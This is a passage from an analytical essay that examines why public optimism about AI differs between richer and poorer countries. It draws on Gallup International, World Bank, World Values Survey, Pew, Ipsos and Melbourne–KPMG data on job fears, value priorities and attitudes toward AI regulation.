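The paper also cites a reason for less-skilled workers to be hopeful. In a 2023 experiment, Noy and Zhang randomly assigned 453 professionals, including marketers and grant writers, to work with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the less skilled writers gained more. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* points out that whether this makes workers more equal depends on whether employers still need them.

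### Fear for one's own job

A poll published in 2026 found that people in poorer countries were more worried that AI could replace their own job. The Gallup International Association, a network of polling organisations separate from the American company Gallup, surveyed 60,458 adults in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026 for its yearly End-of-Year Survey, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. Worldwide, 36 percent were worried and 46 percent were not. The Association's net score, the first share minus the second, was −9 worldwide, calculated from unrounded shares. It was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income economies and −20 in high-income economies.

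The Philippines scored highest, at +61, followed by India (+40), Indonesia (+36), Peru (+33) and Ecuador (+25). Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark all scored below −40. But Kazakhstan, which is much poorer than those four, scored −40, and countries in the same region differed widely. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) gives Malaysia only +9 and Thailand +2.

Net scores can be misleading where few people have jobs. In Pakistan, 13 percent were worried and 10 percent were not, while 52 percent did no paid work and about 26 percent gave no answer. The country's score of +3 reflects the answers of less than a quarter of the sample. Among those who said they were or were not worried, 57 percent were worried, which would give a score of +13. Pollsters also used different methods across countries, interviewing people online in 37, face to face in 13 and by telephone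 in 11.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that interviewees in poorer regions were less likely to mention jobs and the economy. But Anthropic counted concerns that Claude users raised themselves, including concerns about the whole economy, while the Gallup International Association asked a much wider group directly about their own jobs. People answer questions about the economy and about their own jobs differently. In a poll described in Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*, 70 percent of British respondents were concerned about AI's effect on the economy, but only 39 percent about its effect on their own jobs.

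Expecting AI to lead to job losses is also different from worrying about AI. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that roughly seven in ten or more South Korean adults expected such losses in Pew's 2026 survey. Yet South Koreans were the least concerned about AI in general in 2025.

People in poorer countries may worry more about their jobs because losing one would cost them more, even if they are less likely to lose it. Suppose a worker in a rich country has a 20 percent chance of losing a job to AI, which would cost two months' income after unemployment benefits. The expected loss is 0.4 months' income. Suppose a worker in a poor country has a 10 percent chance but would lose eight months' income. The expected loss is then 0.8 months' income, twice that of the worker in the rich country.

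Rich countries also differ from one another. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four countries and found that Danish workers were the least afraid of AI replacing them and the most satisfied with their jobs. The paper describes Britain as much more pessimistic, with only 14 percent of people expecting AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens.

### How many jobs AI could affect

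If people worried about AI in proportion to how much of their work it could do, people in poorer countries would worry less. In a World Bank paper, *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) estimated this exposure using surveys of about 3 million workers in 25 countries. They scored each worker by occupation, using an index that compares the abilities an occupation requires with what AI applications can do. They rescaled the index to run from 0 for dancers to 100 for financial managers, with bus drivers at about 50.

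The average score was 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries, 49 in upper-middle-income countries and 62 in the United States. Only 12 percent of workers in low-income countries and 15 percent in lower-middle-income countries had highly exposed jobs. The paper also cites Cazzaniga and colleagues, who used a different method and estimated that AI could affect up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

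The true gap is probably wider than these scores show. The index relies on descriptions of American jobs, and an accountant in a poor country may do simpler work than an American one, leaving less for AI to take over. Less than half the population of low-income countries has electricity, and only 27 percent use the internet. But the index dates from 2021, so it does not reflect what newer AI systems can do. Exposure also doesn't mean job loss, because AI may make an exposed worker more productive.

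Low exposure could help explain why people in poorer countries are more positive about AI in general. Anthropic suggests that job losses may feel abstract to people who have not yet seen AI at work, especially if they have more urgent money problems. GZERO Media reports that people in rich countries worry especially about white-collar and entry-level jobs. Many white-collar jobs score high on the index.

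But low exposure does not explain why people in poorer countries worry more about their own jobs. The same problem arises within countries. Demombynes and colleagues found that better-educated workers are more exposed, yet less-educated people in the Gallup International Association's poll were more worried. The consequences of losing a job may matter more than the risk, or people may misjudge the risk. National averages could also hide exposed groups. India and the Philippines, which had the two highest worry scores, both have large outsourcing industries that do office and call-centre work for foreign companies.

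### A hypothetical example

Insecurity can make people less optimistic in every country even when the poorer country is more optimistic. In this invented example, 80 percent of people in the rich country are economically secure, compared with 20 percent in the poor country:

| | Secure people favourable to AI | Insecure people favourable to AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country (80% secure) | 50% | 35% | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 35 = 47% |
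| Poor country (20% secure) | 70% | 55% | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 55 = 58% |

In both countries, insecure people are 15 points less favourable than secure ones. Something other than economic security makes both groups in the poor country 20 points more favourable than the same groups in the rich country. The poor country's larger share of insecure people reduces that lead by 9 points, so it is 11 points more favourable overall.

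If 80 percent of people in the poor country became economically secure and nothing else changed, 67 percent would be favourable. The gap would grow from 11 percentage points to 20.

Insecurity could explain the whole 11-point gap only if insecure people were about 18 points *more* favourable than secure people in the same country (11 divided by 0.6, the difference in the share of insecure people).

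If the two populations are the same size, combining them shrinks the difference between secure and insecure people from 15 points to 3.

### Secure and insecure people in the same country

Data on individuals mostly resemble the hypothetical example. In 2023, Ipsos surveyed 22,816 adults in 31 countries. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* describes a lasting divide between enthusiastic emerging markets and wary high-income countries. But it also reports that people with higher incomes or more education tended to trust AI more and be more excited about it. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, better-off workers were also more likely to report that AI saved them time.

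The Wellcome Global Monitor, an earlier survey, suggests that this pattern is not limited to AI. It measured how people expected science and technology to affect jobs where they lived. Gallup reports that people in high-income countries were less positive than people elsewhere. The least educated people in those countries were the most doubtful and, on balance, expected more harm than good.

In the United States, education makes less difference. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* found in December 2024 that about 10 to 13 percent of workers at most levels of education were worried about AI. Workers with doctorates reported no worries. Only 5 percent of all workers worried about losing their job to AI, which makes large differences between groups unlikely.

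The Gallup International Association reported a net job-worry score of +1 among less-educated people and −14 among better-educated people. The Star adds that people with lower incomes were also more worried. These figures appear to combine all the countries, which probably exaggerates the effect of education. Poorer countries have more people with little schooling, so a difference between countries can look like a difference between individuals.

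Income and education are also imperfect measures of economic security, since a poorly paid civil servant may have a more secure job than a well-paid consultant who depends on the next contract. In a survey of more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries by the payroll company ADP, only 22 percent strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination, according to Fortune (2026). A better test of premise 2 would be to ask people about their savings, contracts and access to benefits as well as about AI, then compare people within each country.

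### Age, growth and use of AI

Younger populations could account for part of the gap, about 4.5 points in the earlier example. In Pew's 2025 survey, 59 percent of people in Greece aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. The Economics Observatory reports that no other country had a wider age difference. If age mattered as much everywhere as it does in Greece, the effect would be about 12 points.

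Age might also help explain why people in poorer countries are positive about AI in general but worried about their jobs. The News International reports that in several countries in Pew's 2026 survey, including Canada, France, India and Indonesia, young adults were more likely than older ones to fear that AI would take jobs. The Gallup International Association also found slightly more worry among younger people. A young population could therefore produce both patterns, even if young people in poor and rich countries held the same views.

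Recent economic growth may matter more than the level of income. People who have seen new technology arrive along with better jobs may expect the same from AI. South Korea and Singapore went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime, which could explain why their people are less worried than those in other rich countries. Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, went through a long depression after 2008. Australia is a counterexample, because its economy grew for decades, yet its people are among the most worried.

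Growth might also make people more optimistic in general, not only about AI. The Gallup International Association's survey asked about people's expectations for 2026 too, and Gallup Pakistan describes a sharply divided outlook across 60 countries. Comparing each person's answers about 2026 and about AI would help separate general optimism from optimism about AI.

Lower AI use is a weaker explanation. Frequent users tend to worry less about AI, yet worry is high in rich countries with many daily users, which Gault reports that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Differences in attitudes among rich countries don't track use either. The Economics Observatory cites Microsoft estimates that fewer than 30 percent of people in Denmark use AI, about 35 percent in Britain and more than 60 percent in Singapore. Danes are relaxed about their jobs and Singaporeans are optimistic about AI,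 while the British, whose use lies in between, are pessimistic.

Hearing about AI may have a different effect from using it. In 2025, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 and 12 percent in the two least aware countries that Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* mentions. Pew researcher Moira Fagan told reporters that people who know more about AI are more likely to expect job losses, and that this helps explain the pessimism in rich countries. If she is right, people in poorer countries may become more pessimistic as they hear more about AI, whether or not they become more economically secure.

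### Missing services

A country's poverty could still make people hopeful about AI, even if their own insecurity does not. A well-paid lawyer in a poor country may have no specialist doctor nearby and may send her children to schools short of teachers. She has more to gain from AI than an equally well-paid lawyer in a rich country, though both are secure. This would raise hope among both secure and insecure people, producing a gap like the 20-point difference in the hypothetical example.

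The complaints about schools and business funding in Anthropic's interviews fit this explanation, but they come from Claude users and do not show how much these shortages affect opinion. The explanation also does little to explain opinion in South Korea and Singapore, which have good hospitals and schools. Researchers could test it by comparing people with similar incomes and job security in places with better and worse public services. If it is right, those with worse services should expect more from AI, especially in medicine and education.

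## Value priorities as an explanation of the gap

Premise 2 also attributes the gap in optimism to what people want. A farmer in Pakistan and a designer in Sweden may agree about what AI will do and still judge it differently, because one puts economic growth first and the other personal freedom. The best-known theory of why such priorities differ between rich and poor countries comes from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Good evidence supports it, but it leaves open whether people with either set of priorities should like AI. In recent data, broad values only weakly predict opinions about AI, and they do not vary with development in the way premise 2 requires.

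### Inglehart's theory

Inglehart first made the argument in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971). Inglehart's 2008 retrospective, *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, bases the theory on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about their most pressing needs, so someone who may go hungry puts food and safety ahead of free speech. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values settle by adulthood and reflect the conditions they grew up in. Values in a country that becomes prosperous therefore change slowly, as generations who grew up secure replace those who did not.

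To test this, researchers asked people which goals mattered most. Inglehart calls people "materialists" if they choose goals such as economic growth, stable prices, order and fighting crime. "Post-materialists" choose free speech, more say in government and at work, and a society where ideas count. In six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

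Over the next 35 years, the young did not become materialists as they aged, though critics had expected them to. By 2006 post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists in Western Europe, where materialists had once led by 4 to 1. Differences between countries were much larger. Materialists led by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while post-materialists led by 5 to 1 in Sweden.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in people's youth had no significant effect on their later values, and that education explained why younger generations were more post-materialist. Inglehart's main reply to critics is that each generation gave fewer post-materialist answers when inflation was high, then returned to its earlier level. This is evidence of lasting differences between generations, but it does not show that economic security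 caused them, because differences in education also last.

Rich oil exporters are another difficulty. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) says that people in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are secure but lack the varied, knowledge-based work that encourages independence. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) says instead that many people in the Gulf states did not grow up taking survival for granted. These explanations conflict, but if either is right, national income is an unreliable guide to values.

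### What the theory predicts about AI

Inglehart and Welzel describe two stages of change. As countries industrialise, science and belief in technological progress take over some of the authority that religion had. Later, when most people work with information and take survival for granted, they question authority of every kind and become more wary of technology's risks. If people see AI as one more technology, enthusiasm for it should rise as poor countries industrialise and fall again as they grow rich.

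This explanation fits some of the survey evidence well. People in many middle-income countries are now more positive about AI than people in rich Western countries, and in 2021 fear was greatest in Eastern Africa, where industry is still small. The explanation differs from premise 1 because it puts the peak of optimism at middle incomes.

However, the theory can also support the opposite forecast. Inglehart and Welzel observe that computers and robots have taken over routine tasks and left workers with more room for judgement, which people who value autonomy should like. The prediction depends on what people think AI is for:

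| What people put first | A reason to welcome AI | A reason to distrust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, safety and order | It may bring growth, cheap services and better policing | It may take jobs and unsettle society |
| Autonomy and self-expression | It may remove dull work and help people create things | It may allow surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge |

Comparing generations gives a rough test of this explanation. In most rich countries, older people grew up with less security than younger people and are more materialist. If post-materialism made people suspicious of AI, the young should be more worried, yet Pew's 2025 survey found more worry among older people in every country surveyed. If post-materialism instead made people welcome AI, that would fit the age pattern but not the lower optimism in rich countries. The test is not decisive, because young people's familiarity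 with new technology could be hiding the effect of their values.

### Multiple modernities

All this assumes that countries change in broadly the same direction as they develop, an assumption Inglehart himself qualified. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) studied 65 societies and found that development was associated with more tolerant, trusting and participatory values, but that a Protestant, Catholic, Confucian or Communist past had a lasting effect. Members of different religions within a country differed much less than people from different countries, so the effect comes through national culture rather than individual religious membership. Inglehart and Welzel also deny that modernisation means becoming Western, and they call the United States a deviant case because it is far more religious than other rich societies.

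The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's theory of "multiple modernities" holds that societies modernize by combining science, religion, markets, state power and individual freedom in their own ways, rather than by following one Western model. A devout person who respects authority might then welcome AI as part of a national effort to catch up, while a secular liberal elsewhere might reject it as a tool of control.

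If there is one path, a given value should push survey respondents' opinions of AI in much the same direction everywhere, but if there are several, it could go with enthusiasm in one country and suspicion in another.

### The World Values Survey on AI

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) examines this question with provisional data from the eighth wave of the World Values Survey, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries, from Bangladesh and Nigeria to Sweden and Singapore. Fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. Asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 19,389 respondents chose good and 14,414 chose bad, and the main analysis covers these 33,803 "evaluators". Another 4,730 people had not heard of AI, and about 2,400 did not know, declined to answer or have no recorded answer. After weighting, 57.4 percent of evaluators chose good.

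Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict each evaluator's answer from 287 other pieces of information, excluding the person's country. Given one favourable and one unfavourable person, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best predictor was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better. In separate models for each country, this question regularly ranked among the ten most useful in 20 of the 24 countries, while no other question did so in more than five. Favourable people also tended to be more willing to let experts make decisions, more likely to have been to university or to use email, and more open to immigration.

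Optimism about science is a belief about consequences, not a value priority, and a materialist and a post-materialist can both hold it. Flanders and Nungsari argue that it also differs from an opinion of AI, because AI raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and handing over decisions. Still, the two opinions are similar, and the tendency of people who like technology to like AI does not explain why either opinion is more common in some countries than in others.

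#### Eleven value profiles

The researchers then sorted all the respondents into eleven profiles with similar values and social positions. They left out the AI question because including it would have guaranteed separate groups of enthusiasts and sceptics.

| Profile | Share of respondents (%) | Favourable among evaluators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Secular individualists who value private choice | 9.3 | 62.2 |
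| Traditionalists active in associations | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| Religious mainstream | 12.7 | 60.6 |
| Religious, morally strict supporters of redistribution | 18.4 | 60.3 |
| People who tolerate rule-breaking but favour coercive order | 5.1 | 59.0 |
| Civic joiners who trust institutions | 7.7 | 56.4 |
| Secular moderates | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Secular, cosmopolitan liberals | 9.9 | 54.1 |
| Disadvantaged people who want order | 8.3 | 53.1 |
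| Localists wary of outsiders | 4.9 | 51.1 |
| Religious social traditionalists | 8.8 | 49.1 |

Both halves of the table include religious and secular profiles. The most and least favourable profiles are 13.1 percentage points apart, but a typical profile is only about 4 points from the average. Differences between the profiles account for only 0.70 percent of the variation in individual answers, so two people with nearly the same outlook on religion, family, authority and politics can easily disagree about AI.

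#### Three groups of countries

Finally, Flanders and Nungsari grouped the countries by their average values and their mix of profiles, again without using the AI question:

| Group | Countries | Favourable among evaluators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7 |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3 |
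| Secular-emancipative | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0 |

The mixed group ranks last, but it would rank between the other two if development steadily replaced enthusiasm with suspicion. The secular-emancipative group, in which every member except Thailand is rich, is more favourable than a group that includes Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The order also contradicts the idea that enthusiasm peaks midway through development.

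The religious-traditional countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) do not fit Inglehart and Welzel's account of industrial societies either. They have the evaluators most favourable to AI but the least optimism about science. Within these four countries, people who were more optimistic about science were not clearly more favourable to AI. By contrast, a one-standard-deviation increase in science optimism went with an 8-point rise in the chance of a favourable answer in the mixed group and a 14-point rise in the secular-emancipative group. Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model on 23 countries at a time and tested its predictions on the one left out. It did little or no better than guessing in the four religious-traditional countries. People there are apparently favourable to AI for different reasons than Canadians or Swedes are.

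Some values had different effects in different groups of countries, as the theory of multiple modernities would suggest. Liberal views on personal matters such as divorce and contraception went with favourable opinions of AI in the mixed group but made almost no difference in the secular-emancipative one. This contrast disappeared in an analysis of only the 16 countries where fieldwork began in 2024, so it may not be reliable. In the secular-emancipative countries, people who valued autonomy and political participation more were slightly less favourable to AI. This is the clearest sign in the data of the suspicion that Inglehart and Welzel expected from secure publics.

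Personal resources were usually related to favourability in the opposite direction from the pattern between countries. In the secular-emancipative countries and in four of the eleven profiles, people with more education, money and professional standing were clearly more favourable, after controls for their other values. Yet the religious-traditional group, which has few such resources on average, has the highest favourable share. As in Robinson's census example, the pattern between countries is therefore weak evidence about the people within them.

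#### How far to trust the analysis

The figure of 65.7 percent excludes people who had not heard of AI. Among people who either judged AI or said they had not heard of it, 82.5 percent in the religious-traditional group gave a judgement, compared with 87.0 percent in the mixed group and 94.2 percent in the secular-emancipative group. Multiplying these shares by the favourable shares suggests that, when people who had not heard of AI are included, roughly 54, 50 and 57 percent respectively thought AI good. The mixed group is last by either measure, but the religious-traditional group leads only when people who had not heard of AI are excluded, and the secular-emancipative group leads when they are included.

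Even this correction is uncertain. The surveys in Morocco and Singapore recorded no one as unaware of AI, which may reflect how interviewers asked the question. In seven countries, at least 10 percent of respondents did not know, gave no answer or were not asked. The phrase "good for humanity" also may not mean the same thing in every translation.

The analysis was exploratory, and its methods were developed along the way. Changing the settings of the sorting procedure moved many people to different profiles, although the profiles remained weakly connected with opinions of AI. The sample of 24 countries is just short of Bryan and Jenkins's minimum of 25, and one of the three groups has only four members. Because each person was surveyed only once, the data cannot show whether values cause opinions of AI.

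### Other studies of culture and AI

Surveys from before ChatGPT give similar results. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Respondents were asked whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society, and the share answering "good" ranged from 43.4 percent in France to 84.5 percent in India. Rice and Wu found two clusters, each of which mixed richer and poorer economies. The more positive cluster included India, Italy, Japan and Sweden, and the less positive one included Brazil, Malaysia, the United States and Germany.

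The strongest individual predictor was again a favourable view of science, followed by trust in institutions. If one person had a 50 percent chance of calling AI good, an otherwise similar person one step higher on the three-step question about science would have about a 63 percent chance. More religious people were somewhat less positive. Differences between the economies explained 5 to 7 percent of the variation.

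The individual characteristics in the study predicted opinion best in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and worst in India and Malaysia. Researchers chose most of these characteristics based on earlier work in Western countries, so the set may omit whatever shapes opinion elsewhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 28.3 percent covered the United States and only 10.4 percent compared several countries.

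Wang (2025) tested the effect of national culture more directly by adding the psychologist Geert Hofstede's country scores, on dimensions such as individualism, to a survey of 20 countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wang found that personal characteristics explained most of the differences in opinion. Men, younger people and better-educated people were more positive about AI.

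Brauner and colleagues asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate possible future developments in AI. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, while the Germans expected less benefit and more harm. Benefits had about twice the influence of risks on how the Germans valued each development, whereas the two had about equal influence in the Chinese sample. The ratings therefore do not support the common explanation that individualistic Germans give more weight to risks. Both were convenience samples, so they cannot represent either country.

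Culture may also affect opinions of AI through people's ideas about particular jobs. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and religious workers. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they thought the job needed human qualities that AI lacked. Countries differed in the qualities people expected of a judge, for example, and in whether people thought AI could have them. A country's level of fear could therefore differ between occupations, which a single scale from survival to self-expression would not predict.

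### Trust in institutions and experience of government

Trust in institutions could affect opinions of AI in two ways, which Flanders and Nungsari call stewardship and substitution. Under stewardship, people welcome AI because they trust officials and companies to manage it. Under substitution, they welcome it because they distrust officials and hope a machine will treat them more fairly, as Howell suggested of people under corrupt governments.

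Most within-country evidence favours stewardship. Rice and Wu found that people who trusted institutions more were significantly more positive about AI in 17 of the 20 economies. Flanders and Nungsari likewise found that people in the mixed and secular-emancipative groups were more favourable to AI if they considered their institutions honest and competent. But their survey had no question on whether people wanted AI to replace anyone, so substitution may still occur in some places.

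Trust explains less well why some countries are more optimistic than others. The three economies where Rice and Wu found no significant effect of trust, India, Taiwan and South Korea, were among the four most positive. With trust, views of science, education and religion held constant, the odds of a favourable answer there were still six to seven times those in the United States. The raw percentages imply odds only about three to four times as high, so these characteristics do not explain why the three economies were more positive than the United States.

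Political systems may explain more of the gap. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared national averages from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. They found that people in less democratic countries accepted and trusted AI more. Controlling for democracy reduced the lead of emerging economies over advanced ones by 35 to 40 percent. With further controls for income, education, age and knowledge of AI, the lead became small or statistically insignificant.

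Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to governments that do not explain their decisions may object less to unexplained decisions by an algorithm. The link between democracy scores and acceptance also held when they used scores from 2017, so it is not simply the result of recent AI weakening democracy. But 47 national averages are too few to separate the effects of so many related characteristics, and the survey relied on online panels.

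Inglehart and Welzel argue that self-expression values help to create democracy, so a democracy score may partly measure those values. Kiss and Rosa-García tried to rule this out by controlling for an index of individualism, and the link with democracy remained. However, the index covers only one aspect of culture and was missing for some countries.

### How much of the gap values could explain

Values could explain the gap only if they differed greatly between countries and had a large, consistent effect on opinions of AI. They do differ greatly, as the ratios for Pakistan and Sweden show, but their effect on opinions of AI does not appear to be large and consistent.

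The eleven profiles give a rough upper limit on the difference that values could explain. If each profile had the same opinion of AI everywhere, a country made up entirely of the most favourable profile would differ by 13 points from one made up entirely of the least favourable. Real countries contain a mixture of profiles, so the difference due to values would usually be much smaller. India and France were 41 points apart in Rice and Wu's data. Values could have larger effects if they influence opinion differently in each country, as some evidence suggests, but then a country's level of development would not predict whether they make opinion more or less favourable.

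The evidence on values therefore does not support premise 2. Richer countries have different priorities, but nobody has shown that these priorities make their people less optimistic about AI. A more direct test would compare materialists and post-materialists within each country. Flanders and Nungsari did not report that comparison, but the World Values Survey has long included Inglehart's questions about national goals. If its final data include the responses, researchers could check whether people who put growth and order first are more favourable to AI than their compatriots, and whether that holds in both Bangladesh and Sweden.

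## Does optimism about AI mean wanting less regulation?

Optimism about AI mostly does not mean wanting less regulation. In nearly every country surveyed, including very optimistic ones, most people want rules for AI. But people in optimistic countries are more likely to think their present rules are enough, or even excessive. Premise 3 depends on this difference shaping the law, but governments often fail to act on much clearer public wishes.

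### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

A nurse in Jakarta whose hospital is about to adopt the medical chatbot might expect it to help her patients and also want the law to require tests before any hospital can buy such a product. She might believe that Indonesia's rules on medical devices already require such tests, and trust the health ministry to tighten the rules if necessary. Depending on the question, a pollster could count her as an optimist, a supporter of regulation, someone who sees no need for new regulation, or someone who trusts her government.

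Her brother also expects the chatbot to help and wants tests. But he thinks that no existing rule covers it and that the ministry would write a bad one. He is as optimistic as his sister, but he wants a new law much more than she does.

People can want AI to be regulated without wanting more regulation, because wanting more depends on how much they think already exists. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, showed that Americans' support for more defence spending fell after spending rose. Similarly, a Finn who wants more AI regulation and an Egyptian who wants less could favour the same law if they believe their countries currently regulate AI to different degrees.

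### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covers all four attitudes. Researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, about 1,000 in each country. For many questions, they randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and staff management, generative AI, or AI in general. They used the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts 30 of the countries as advanced economies and 17 as emerging ones. The emerging group includes two rich countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but no low-income ones.

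| Share of people who | Advanced economies (%) | Emerging economies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39 | 57 |
| Expect benefits from AI | 79 | 90 |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 38 | 50 |
| Are concerned about negative outcomes | 79 | 78 |
| Think current rules and safeguards are sufficient | 37 | 55 |
| Think there is too much AI regulation | 20 | 38 |
| Have confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest | 64 | 84 |
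| Have the same confidence in their government | 58 | 65 |

People in emerging economies see more benefits from AI than people in advanced ones, but are just as concerned about harm. Mixed feelings are common everywhere. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 percent of all respondents felt optimistic and 61 percent felt worried, so at least 29 percent must have felt both.

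#### Whether regulation is needed

Seventy percent of respondents agreed that AI regulation was needed and 17 percent disagreed. Support was highest in Finland, at 86 percent, and lowest in India, at 48 percent, and the United Arab Emirates, at 57 percent. India was the only country without a majority in favour. Both India and the United Arab Emirates were very optimistic about AI, which fits premise 3.

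The gap in support for regulation between the emerging and advanced economies is at most 11 points, though, compared with 18 points for trust. It would reach 11 only if the 17 emerging economies were the 17 countries with the least support for regulation, in which case their average would be about 63 percent, compared with 74 percent in the advanced economies.

Changes over time also count against the premise. In the 17 countries that the researchers had surveyed in 2022, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50 to 41 percent by late 2024. If optimism reduces demand for regulation, that demand should have grown, but it stayed at 71 percent.

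#### Whether present rules are enough

Answers to the questions about existing rules give Premise 3 more support. People in emerging economies were 18 points more likely both to call those rules sufficient and to say there was too much regulation. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a majority said there was too much.

But those four countries, plus China and Nigeria, account for much of the gap. In these six, an average of 69 percent called the rules sufficient, compared with 47 percent in the other 11 emerging economies, only 10 points above the advanced economies. Two of the six are rich, and most have authoritarian governments, so the result may have more to do with politics than with development. Kiss and Rosa-García drew a similar conclusion about trust in AI from the same survey.

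The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 83 percent of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49 percent, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5 percent, although the European Union's AI Act applies there. Believing that the rules were sufficient was strongly correlated with trusting AI (0.67). Since so few people know the rules, it seems more likely that people who trust AI assume the rules are adequate than that good rules make them trust AI.

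Some survey respondents may also agree with any statement they are given. In the United Arab Emirates, 57 percent agreed that regulation was needed and more than half agreed that there was too much of it, so at least 7 percent agreed with both. Someone who wants a few good rules instead of many bad ones could consistently hold both views, but the overlap could also reflect a habit of agreeing. If that habit is more common in emerging economies, surveys would exaggerate both how satisfied people there are with the rules and how much they object to them.

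### Trust in governments to regulate AI

In its 2025 survey, Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report that 55 percent did and 32 percent did not in the median country. Trust ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece, but it had little to do with national income, averaging 56 percent in the nine middle-income countries and 54 percent in the 16 high-income ones. In Germany, 70 percent of people trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 33 percent in Argentina.

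Ipsos asked people in 30 countries a similar question, whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that 54 percent did on average, with Singapore highest at 81 percent and the United States lowest at 31 percent. In Argentina, 61 percent did, nearly double Pew's figure. Ipsos surveyed Argentines online and Pew interviewed them face to face, which may explain part of the difference.

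In 19 of Pew's countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51 percent of the excited group did, compared with 16 percent of the concerned group. Pew found no significant difference in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Turkey, all middle-income countries. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most countries, so some of the answers probably reflect opinions of the current government.

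People who trust officials may support strict rules because they expect officials to apply them sensibly, or see no need for rules because they expect officials to step in anyway. Distrust is just as ambiguous, as the nurse's brother shows.

Questions about particular rules are more informative. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79 percent of people thought products and services using AI should have to disclose it, and Stanford HAI reports that this view was common in all 30 countries. Another survey, by Ipsos and Google, asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Worldwide, 58 percent chose advances and 41 percent regulation, but people in India and South Africa were more likely to choose regulation. Yet Indians were the least likely to tell the Melbourne researchers that regulation was needed. They may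 care more about protecting livelihoods than about controlling AI itself, which would fit with their being very worried about their own jobs.

### The Middle East and North Africa in 2026

A newer survey found both optimism about AI and support for regulating it. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that hosts an annual investment conference in Riyadh, published the survey in October 2026. In the Middle East and North Africa, 66 percent of respondents expected AI to create more good jobs than it destroys, the highest share of any region, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026).

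*مؤشر "أولويات مبادرة مستقبل الاستثمار"* (2026), published in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that 72 percent of Saudi respondents said AI had improved their daily lives, compared with 60 percent across the 32 countries surveyed. Yet 83 percent of Saudi respondents supported global rules for AI, and 79 percent opposed letting it make final decisions in sensitive fields.

This seems to conflict with the Melbourne survey, in which most Saudis said there was too much AI regulation, but the questions concern different rules. A Saudi shopkeeper might want international limits on powerful foreign companies and fewer permits at home. The FII Institute also has an interest in presenting Saudi Arabia favorably. It produced the previous edition with Ipsos, which surveyed more than 60,000 people (FII Institute, *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025 Full Report*, 2025).

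Support for international rules extends well beyond the Gulf. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 76 percent of people wanted international law to regulate AI, including at least 60 percent in every country.

### When governments follow public opinion

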